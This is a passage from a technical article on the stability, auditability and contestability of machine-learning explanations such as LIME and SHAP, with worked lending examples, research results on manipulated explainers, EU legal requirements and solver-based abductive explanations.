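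| adult | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| connect-4 | nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That fits the results for MNIST and coil2000 but not those for iris or mux6. Some overlap is due to chance, especially with few features. Two random rankings of the four features in iris would have an average overlap of just under 0.5, so the observed 0.84 is good but not extraordinary agreement. For the 57 features in spambase, chance would give only about 0.03, so the observed 0.42 is far from no correlation, even though the tools must often rank different features first.

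The comparison measures how much the rankings disagree but doesn't show which is better. The disagreement also reflects both estimation errors and the difference between the two definitions. SHAP's exact algorithm handled the logistic regressions and decision trees, but the other models required sampling. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and nuSHAP's scores add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.0013, which is less than the error that nuSHAP's settings allow. Unless a few pixels get most of the credit, nuSHAP's guarantee is too weak to establish which pixels rank highest.

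## How much do explanations change when nothing important has changed?

People who receive an explanation usually assume that they would get much the same one if they asked again. Stability is how little an explanation changes after a change that should not matter. Five such changes are common: a new random seed, a slightly different input, the same facts recorded in different columns, a retrained model that is equally accurate, and a different explanation method.

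### Running the software again

LIME draws new samples every time it runs, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021), Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez ran LIME 100 times with default settings on one small photo with eight superpixels. One superpixel was clearly the most important and another clearly the least, but the order of the other six was unclear. The runs agreed more when each one drew more samples, while adding more runs only gave a more reliable measure of how much they agreed.

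Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put intervals on the weights. Their method, BayesLIME, treats the black box's output for a sample $z$ as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error:

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The error has a smaller variance for samples close to the instance, so those samples count for more. BayesLIME starts with a prior distribution for the weights $\phi$ and the error variance $\sigma^2$, and updates both using the black box's outputs. This gives a probability distribution for each weight, centred on LIME's usual weight. The distribution's spread gives a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the weight with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. BayesSHAP does the same with KernelSHAP's kernel.

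The intervals also help a user decide how many samples to draw. If each interpretable feature is present in half the samples, getting every weight to within $w$ with 95% probability takes roughly

$$N \approx \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi}\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2$$

samples, where $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error and $\bar\pi$ is the average kernel weight. For our lender with all eight inputs equally weighted, $s^2$ is 1/16 and $\bar\pi$ is 1, so about 380 samples are enough for a margin of 0.05. When Slack and colleagues explained images of handwritten digits, the number needed for their stricter margins ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image.

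Depending on the data, BayesLIME's 95% intervals computed from 100 samples contained the weights obtained from 10,000 samples in 91% to 97% of cases, and BayesSHAP's in 88% to 98%. The intervals therefore measure sampling noise fairly well.

But the "true" weights in this test come from the same linear fit, so the test can't show whether that fit describes the black box. With more samples, the interval for the weight of our applicant's income shrinks around 1/4, yet the surrogate still gives this approved applicant a score of only 1/2. BayesLIME reports this misfit separately, through the error term. Its intervals on the weights don't account for the misfit or for the choice of kernel width, which can move income's weight from 0.25 to 0.81. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like LIME and SHAP, can fail on highly non-linear models.

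### A slightly different input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how much explanations differ between similar inputs. They divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and look for the largest ratio within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

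Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$. This measure is a local version of the Lipschitz bounds from earlier sections, applied to the explanation instead of the model. It is a worst-case measure, but for LIME and SHAP the compute budget allowed only 40 evaluations per search, so the true maximum may be higher than the value found.

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but that their explanations of a neural network with two inputs varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding a little noise to an image of a digit barely changed the classifier's probabilities, but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. They concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP were less stable than methods that use the model's gradient, though those had problems too. An almost invisible change to a photo of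 a dog moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but produced a very different gradient map.

Some of LIME's instability on this measure is sampling noise. If explanations from two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.01, the explanations for two inputs 0.001 apart will differ by about 10 times the distance between the inputs, even if the model treats them identically. Slack and colleagues used the same measure and found their Bayesian versions 53% more stable on average than LIME and SHAP with the same number of samples. They chose the samples where the surrogate was most uncertain, so less noise probably explains much of the gain.

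Even without noise, a good explanation sometimes has to change when the decision doesn't. Suppose our applicant finds a guarantor. The lender's decision stays the same, but the exact SHAP scores for income and debt fall from 7/24 to 2/24 each, and the guarantor's score rises from −5/24 to 5/24. These changes correctly reflect the lender's rule, because the guarantor alone is now enough for approval. An explainer that gave the same scores in both cases would be more stable but less accurate.

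LIME's bins cause a different kind of jump, which comes from the explainer rather than the model. If a £1 raise moves an applicant's income into the next bin, the surrogate compares that income with a different range, so the weight can change even for a linear model. To tell the two kinds of jump apart, we can first rerun the explainer on the same input to see how much the explanation varies by chance. We can then change the same features in the two inputs being compared and see whether the model responds differently.

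Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation's purpose also matters. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, including any reliance on background noise in an image. But someone studying the phenomenon the model predicts wants only the influences that persist across similar inputs, so they may need an explanation that is more stable than the model. A refused applicant needs to see the erratic behaviour too, because a quirk of the model may be why the lender refused them.

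### The same facts in different columns

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age had the highest SHAP score, 0.99. They then divided ages into 12 equally wide ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age's score fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. The model and the SHAP software did not change, and both explanations implied the same prediction.

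Changing how race was encoded had a similar effect. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, while 98% of the explanations still implied the model's original prediction. A company could use such an encoding to hide a feature's influence.

In other tests, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each encoding, and the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places. These larger changes are weaker evidence against SHAP, because a model given only broad age ranges has less information about age and may really use it less.

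The way features are encoded can change an explanation even when the scores are exact and the encoding keeps all the information the model uses. For the applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor, the guarantor scores 5/24 and income and debt score 2/24 each, so the guarantor ranks first. The lender could replace income and debt on its form with a single box, "can afford the loan", which is "yes" when income is high and debt is low. It would still make the same decision about everyone, but the guarantor and the new feature would tie at 3/16 each.

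Neither set of scores is wrong. Shapley's formula divides the credit among the features, and the form determines what the features are, so a ranking of features depends partly on the form.

### A retrained model

Training usually involves some randomness, so a company that retrains its model on the same data can get a different model with the same accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits any ranking of features. They consider three properties:

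- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

They assume that when two features are collinear (strongly correlated), one of the equally good models gives the first feature the larger attribution and another gives it to the second. They call this assumption the Rashomon property.

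No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say income above home ownership. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the model that gives home ownership the larger attribution. But a ranking that is faithful to that model must put home ownership first.

The earlier lending models, one using only income and the other only home ownership, are such a pair. Their interventional scores rank the two features in opposite orders. The conditional scores are stable, since they are the same for both models, but they leave the two features tied.

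The theorem depends on the models disagreeing, and correlation alone doesn't guarantee that. If every retrained model relies more on income than on home ownership, one ranking can be faithful to all of them. Correlation makes disagreement likely because training can replace one feature with the other with little loss of accuracy. Caraker and colleagues calculate that when two features are perfectly interchangeable, two retrained models rank them in different orders half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

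These rankings use each feature's average absolute SHAP score over many people. The proof also applies to one person's scores if the models disagree about that person. Caraker and colleagues also argue that, on average, individual scores vary between models at least as much as the population averages do.

Their solution is to train many models and average the attributions. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, two single models disagreed about a correlated pair 18.7% of the time. The rate is well below half, probably because one of the two features fits any finite dataset slightly better. Averaging over 25 models reduced the disagreement to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model left the disagreement at 18.8%, because resampling only addresses noise in the explanation. Intervals like BayesSHAP's can't detect disagreement between models.

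The number of models needed depends on how close the two features' average attributions are. Suppose the attributions differ by $\Delta$ on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$ between models. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, we need about $2.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, so we would need about 120 models. If the features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough. The averages approach a tie, and the user has to report a tie instead of ranking the features by tiny differences.

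So averaging loses completeness for such pairs. It also loses faithfulness to any single model, which is a serious problem for an applicant whom one model refused. The company can avoid this second problem by basing its decisions on the average of all the models' outputs. Because SHAP scores are linear, the averaged scores are then the exact scores of the model in use.

### A different method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the numbers assigned to features were not comparable between methods.

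Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, each of which equals 1 for perfect agreement. The last column compares LIME and KernelSHAP on a network that classifies photos, with superpixels as features.

| Measure | What it compares | LIME and KernelSHAP on photos |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features in common | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 0.85 |
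| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | order of all chosen features | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.93 |

Agreement was much worse for text. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, the comparison covered the 11 most important words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which means the two methods put the same word in the same position less than one time in ten. For a network trained on the Compas data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On photos, two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

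High feature agreement can also be misleading. The Compas data has only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five from each explanation. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and pairs of random lists would average 0.71.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers ran the methods until the explanations stopped changing or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. The methods disagree mainly because they calculate different things. For our original applicant, LIME with a wide kernel ranks the missing guarantor first, and SHAP ranks it last. Both results are exact, so more computing power would not make them agree.

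In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, participants chose it 67% of the time. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A better approach is to decide what question the explanation should answer, then pick a method that answers it.

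### How far can an explanation move?

If a model changes smoothly, its SHAP scores can't jump. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ and $d$ features, exact interventional scores satisfy

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

To see why, suppose a rating changes by at most 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, and two applicants differ only in that one earns £1,000 more. The expected output for any set of known features is an average of ratings, so it differs by at most 0.01 between the two applicants. A feature's contribution is the difference between two expected outputs, so it can differ by at most 0.02. Each SHAP score is an average of such contributions and has the same limit. With ten features, the whole list of scores can change by at most $0.02\sqrt{10}$, or about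 0.06.

This worst-case guarantee covers every pair of inputs, but it requires a known Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute for realistic networks. Lin and colleagues also describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases. The idea is still useful in practice, since they found that training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to make a network smoother, made the Shapley values more stable.

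Conditional scores have a larger limit, because changing a known feature also changes which people we average over. If income almost determines home ownership, a small change in income can replace most of the comparison group. When a model is retrained, however, conditional scores have the smaller limit. Lin and colleagues show that they can differ between two models by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest difference between the models' outputs on realistic inputs. The limit for interventional scores also depends on differences on unrealistic inputs. Our two lenders give the same output for every applicant who exists, so their conditional scores have to be identical, but their interventional scores can be very different.

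How much LIME's explanations can change between nearby inputs depends on its settings. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, for a version of LIME that draws continuous samples with standard deviation $\sigma$, the weights change by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $G$ is the model's steepest slope. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit but makes the explanation less local.

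Many models are smooth almost everywhere, with a few steep regions that make $L$ very large. A probabilistic version of the bound allows for exceptions. As Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, a model is probabilistically Lipschitz if

$$P\bigl(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

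for two inputs drawn at random from the data. The same probability for explanations, with its own constant $\lambda$ in place of $L$, is the explainer's astuteness. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a lower bound on SHAP's astuteness. With ordinary Euclidean distance, its $\lambda$ is $2\sqrt{d}\,L$, the same constant as in the worst-case bound. Simpson and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and two gradient methods. These guarantees hold for most pairs of similar applicants, but an applicant close to a steep threshold may be one of the exceptions.

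### Certified stability

Some papers use "stability" in a slightly different sense. Suppose an explanation selects a few important features, and the classifier gives the right label when we hide all the others. The explanation is stable if revealing some of the hidden features doesn't change the label. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* that relaxed versions of this property hold if the classifier's output changes only slowly as features are hidden or revealed.

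Suppose revealing one feature changes each class's score by at most 0.05, and the top class leads by 0.32. Each revealed feature can then reduce the lead by at most 0.10, so revealing any three can't change the label. Ordinary classifiers rarely come with such a limit. Xue and colleagues create one by smoothing, or averaging the classifier's outputs over many copies of the input with randomly hidden features. Their guarantee holds in the worst case, but only for the smoothed classifier, so a company has to use that classifier to make its decisions.

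Smoothing can make a classifier less accurate. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier methods for needing heavy smoothing and often giving conservative guarantees. Their alternative, soft stability, is the probability that the label stays the same when we reveal hidden features at random. They estimate it by sampling, which works for any classifier, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. The guarantee is probabilistic so, as with the rules from Anchors, revealing some set of features may still change the label even if no sampled set did.

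Even the worst-case version is weaker than a sufficient set, because the features it reveals always have the instance's own values.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explainer that gives every applicant the same scores is perfectly stable on the local Lipschitz measure but explains nothing. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found a less extreme conflict between stability and accuracy when it tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough to provide a correct answer for comparison. SHAP was the most stable method on the local Lipschitz measure. LIME appeared to be the least stable overall, but its explanations were the most accurate.

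A recent stability score has the same limitation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index equal to $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation after small, realistic changes. The index is calculated separately for noisy inputs, redundant features, retraining and shifts in the data, which helps to locate a problem. But because $\Delta$ is an average, rare large changes may hardly affect the index. If $\Delta$ is an ordinary distance, the index also depends on the units. An average change of 0.1 in a probability gives an index of 0.91, and the same change expressed as 10 percentage points gives 0.09.

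Sengupta and colleagues report widespread failures among popular methods, including those based on Shapley values. Mutual information was among the measures that scored consistently higher. It describes how strongly a feature and the model's output are related across the whole dataset and doesn't explain individual predictions, so a small change to one applicant's data barely affects it.

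## Can the person who receives an explanation check it?

A lender that refuses an application usually also supplies the explanation. It may prefer one that looks harmless, because an applicant who learns that the model penalises their ethnicity could sue. Researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations conceal that the model relies on a sensitive attribute such as race. But a lender rarely needs to build such a model, because it can choose from many explanations that are all technically correct.

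### Choosing a convenient explanation

Suppose our lender refuses an applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, and computes exact SHAP scores relative to a single reference person. If that person has high income, low debt and no guarantor, debt gets a score of −1 and the other features get zero. If the reference person has high income, high debt and a guarantor, the missing guarantor gets −1 and the other features get zero. By choosing the reference person, the lender can blame either feature for the whole refusal, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal a mistake.

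Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable when interests conflict. Developers who debug their own model all want the most useful explanation. But when a customer contests a bank's refusal, the bank can choose the method, its settings, the background data and even the model to produce an explanation that suits it. The customer has no single correct explanation to compare the result with, because none exists.

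Their experiments show how much choice a provider has. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient. On the German credit data, a common type of black box had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

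A regulator could require all lenders to use the same explanation method with the same settings. That would remove some of the lenders' freedom, but they would still choose their own models. Even an examiner who can read all the source code would struggle to argue that a lender should have picked a different, equally accurate model.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can query the model doesn't need the provider's explanations, because the examiner can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on independently chosen data. They acknowledge that a provider who deals with the same people for years has a reason to be truthful, since it could lose their trust by giving a false explanation. A loan applicant, however, may only ever get one explanation.

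### Pooling explanations

An applicant can't check much alone, but applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what a group of users, perhaps organised by a charity, could find out this way.

We can treat an explanation as a region around the instance plus a simple classifier that is supposed to match the black box within that region. For an anchor, the region contains every input that satisfies the rule, and the simple classifier always predicts the same label. LIME and gradient explanations fit this description if we read them as linear classifiers for a neighbourhood. SHAP doesn't fit, because its scores come with neither a region nor predictions for other inputs.

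The group can then look for other members in the same region. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it approves people with high incomes. If 1,000 members share their decisions and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, about 500 members have high incomes, and the lender refused about 125 of them. The group then knows the explanation is wrong for about a quarter of the people it covers.

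This works because the region is large. The locality of a set of explanations, $\lambda$, is the share of the population that falls into the smallest region. (A small $\lambda$ therefore means very local explanations.) The group chooses an error rate $\gamma$ above which it considers an explanation unacceptable, and wants to estimate the share of unacceptable explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of members it needs is at most

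$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

$\epsilon_2$ is the error allowed in the estimated share, and $\epsilon_1$ sets how sharply the group applies its threshold $\gamma$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$, the group may count explanations with error rates between 9% and 11% as either above or below the threshold.

The second term is usually larger. Measuring an error rate to within $\gamma\epsilon_1$, or one percentage point here, takes roughly $1/(\gamma\epsilon_1)^2 = 10{,}000$ people in the region. The group therefore needs about 40,000 members if the region contains a quarter of the population, and about 10 million if the region contains one person in a thousand.

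A cleverer method can't avoid this dependence on $\lambda$. For every auditing method and almost any continuous population, there are a classifier and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate with probability at least 1/3, if the number of members $n$ satisfies

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = \max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$$

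where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the number of members needed therefore grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

If each region contains only one other member, the group can learn only the average error rate by combining evidence from many regions. An average of 10% could mean that every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region, or that half are perfect and half are wrong for 20%. With a threshold of 15%, no explanation is unacceptable in the first case, and half are in the second. Two other members in each region would be enough to distinguish these cases, because both would contradict the explanation twice as often in the second. The proof constructs harder cases, which even larger numbers of members per region cannot distinguish.

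### Why many features make regions tiny

If a rule has $k$ yes-or-no conditions and half the population independently meets each one, the rule applies to $1/2^k$ of the population. With ten conditions that is one person in 1,024, and with 30 it is fewer than one in a billion.

Explanations that use a linear classifier can have tiny regions even when the model is simple. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three concentric spheres that lie close together, where the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the inner and outer ones. If the explanation's region is a large ball around a point on the outer sphere, the spheres curve too much within it for a flat boundary to separate the labels. In $d$ dimensions, any linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data.

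| Features | Largest share of the data in the region |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

With 20 features, the group would need over a billion members to expect even one other person in the region. The provider could make up such an explanation, and nobody in the group would have the data to contradict it.

Explanations may be easier to audit on real data than on these spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of images have similarly tiny regions, but they did not measure any. They also note that Anchors searches for rules with high coverage, so people can audit its explanations for tabular data with few features. Even then, passing the audit shows only that the explanations match the model within their regions. The explanations could still mislead people, for example by leaving out the reason an applicant would object to most.

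### When auditing becomes easier

If an explanation states the region it covers, an auditor who can choose the queries can draw inputs from that region instead of waiting for customers who fall inside it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 random queries are enough to measure the explanation's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% probability, however small the region is. The auditor can test anchors this way, and could also test the gradient explanations with a stated radius that Günther and colleagues propose.

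Knowing that the model is simple can help even more. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode that may stand in for race. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in the postcode. If at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one.

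If the auditor knows that the model is linear, one query can be enough to find out whether it uses a feature such as postcode. The provider returns the decision for an applicant and the nearest input with a different decision. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the differences between the two inputs are proportional to the model's weights. The model therefore uses the postcode if and only if the two inputs have different postcodes.

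Anchors help less, because the worst-case number of queries for a linear model with $d$ features still grows roughly in proportion to $d$, as it does without explanations. Typical anchors did reduce the number in experiments. If the provider of a decision tree shows the path that led to each decision, the number of queries is at most proportional to the number of nodes.

These results show that a good explanation can replace hundreds of queries, which partly rebuts the claim that explanations are useless to an examiner with query access. But the single-query audit works only with the exact nearest input and a provider who answers truthfully.

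### Catching or preventing manipulation

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a test for models that hide their behaviour from LIME and SHAP. It checks how consistent a model's answers are with its answers for similar cases, and raises an alarm if a score exceeds a threshold. They tried it on the Compas, German credit and US community crime datasets.

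With the right threshold, the test caught every manipulated model and raised no false alarms. Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 worked for LIME, so an auditor who had to choose a threshold for LIME in advance could easily have picked one that didn't work.

A second method discards suspicious answers before it computes the explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how highly LIME ranked the features that a Compas model actually used. Manipulation lowered this score from 0.31 to as little as 0.10, and the method brought it back to at least 0.30.

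Both methods need query access and representative data that the auditor collected independently. The tests used only one known kind of manipulation and very simple models that based their decisions on a single sensitive feature. It is unclear how well the methods would work on a model that uses race only slightly, or against a provider who knows about the test and tries to evade it.

Cryptography can prevent some kinds of cheating. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the bank publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, the bank sends a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The customer can check this proof without learning anything else about the weights. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to LIME's sampling, so the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it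 gets an explanation it likes.

In tests on three datasets about income and credit, producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 samples, far fewer than its default. The proof also doesn't protect the recipient if a bank trained its model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

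### Is an explanation enough to contest a decision?

Suppose a truthful LIME explanation gives the size of the requested loan a positive weight. The applicant thinks this reveals a mistake, because larger loans are harder to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what follows if the applicant is right about loans.

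When a lender uses LIME to explain a refusal and the surrogate fits well enough, the model's estimate of the probability of repayment is provably wrong for some input close to the applicant's, though it may still be right for the applicant. Anchors and counterfactual explanations can support a slightly stronger conclusion, that the model makes a wrong decision for some nearby input. But most models make such mistakes, so this is a weak reason to overturn a particular refusal.

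They propose three kinds of evidence that should count by the lender's own standards. One is disagreement between equally good models. If the lender trains 100 models in the same way and 30 of them would approve the applicant, then at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about this person, whatever the right decision is. This shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, but not that the refusal was wrong, since the 70 models that refuse may be right.

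Applicants have a stronger case against a refusal when it was based on incorrect data. If the lender recorded a debt that the applicant has paid off, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To find such errors, applicants need to see their data and try alternative inputs.

People can also present facts that the model did not use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software, for example, could show earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence does not increase an ideal decision-maker's average number of mistakes. In practice, someone has to judge how much the new facts matter, because the model has no input for them.

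Providing all this would be expensive and could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't help people contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them. Their argument works best when both sides want accurate decisions. They leave open who should supply and judge the evidence when one side doesn't.

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They consider information sufficient for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it wouldn't justify overturning the decision. The statement "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" clearly meets this standard.

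It is hard to make an employer reveal that a sensitive attribute affected its decision. The employer could truthfully say instead that one more internship would have been enough, which helps the applicant with the next application but not with a complaint. Checking every combination of sensitive attributes takes much more work as attributes are added, since there are seven possible combinations of changes to three yes-or-no attributes and 1,023 for ten.

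Huang and Grote therefore suggest that the applicant should choose the queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The number of queries would have to be limited, because unlimited access could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. To find errors in the data, they recommend simply showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct.

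The two papers set different standards of evidence, but both argue that applicants should be able to see their data and query the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls an explanation given without this access "explanation without evidence". An applicant told only "insufficient credit history" cannot verify this or find out how the lender treated similar people.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, express their point of view and have a human intervene. An accompanying recital mentions a right to an explanation, but as Bordt and colleagues point out, recitals are not binding in the way articles are. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores.

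The court went further in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach a result from their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. That court or authority could serve as the independent examiner that pooled explanations can't replace.

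Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of system that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system must clearly explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't prescribe a method or a level of accuracy for the explanation.

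The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Since the right to an explanation covers only systems that count as high-risk, it may have little practical effect before then.

Financial supervisors are aware of the technical problems. In a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that existing explanation techniques, including SHAP and LIME, can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They nevertheless suggest that regulators could accept models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the firm has adequate safeguards.

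## Can explanations be given worst-case guarantees, and at what cost?

Someone with access to a model's internals can often prove that a rule has no exceptions, which queries alone can't do. The usual method translates the model into logical constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist. To test whether some features force a prediction, we fix them at the instance's values and add the constraint that the prediction must be different. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves there is no solution, the features are a sufficient set, and the guarantee covers every input in the domain.

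### Freeing one feature at a time

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set without unnecessary features. To find one, we start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. After each step, the solver looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, we fix the feature again. Here is the procedure for our applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor:

| Feature we free | Still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
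|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | income, debt | none | guarantor stays free |
| debt | income | high income, high debt, no guarantor | fix debt again |
| income | debt | low income, low debt, no guarantor | fix income again |

This leaves {income, debt}. One pass is enough, because freeing more features later can't remove a counterexample already found. The method therefore needs one solver call per feature.

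The result is minimal, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set, because it depends on the order in which features are tested. If the applicant also has a guarantor, testing that feature first leaves {income, debt}, while testing it last leaves the smaller set {guarantor}.

Testing every feature separately would be faster, but the features that pass can't always be freed together. For the applicant with a guarantor, each feature passes when the other two are fixed, yet freeing all three would allow refusals. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that separate tests can safely identify only features that must stay fixed. If freeing one feature produces a counterexample while all the others are fixed, that feature belongs to every sufficient set.

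### Which models can a solver handle?

We can check whether fixing a set of features guarantees a decision tree's prediction by testing whether any input with those values can reach a leaf with a different label. For a linear model, we give every free feature its least favourable value and compute the score. Both checks are fast, so we can also find one abductive explanation quickly.

A random forest is harder to check because a counterexample has to reach a suitable leaf in many trees, and the number of combinations of leaves grows exponentially with the number of trees. In a typical neural network, each neuron outputs either zero or its input, so each added neuron can double the number of cases. Bassan and colleagues note that checking such a network is NP-complete. *PyXAI* (2026), a set of slides about an explanation tool, lists random forests, boosted trees and binarized neural networks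 among the models for which many explanation tasks are NP-hard.

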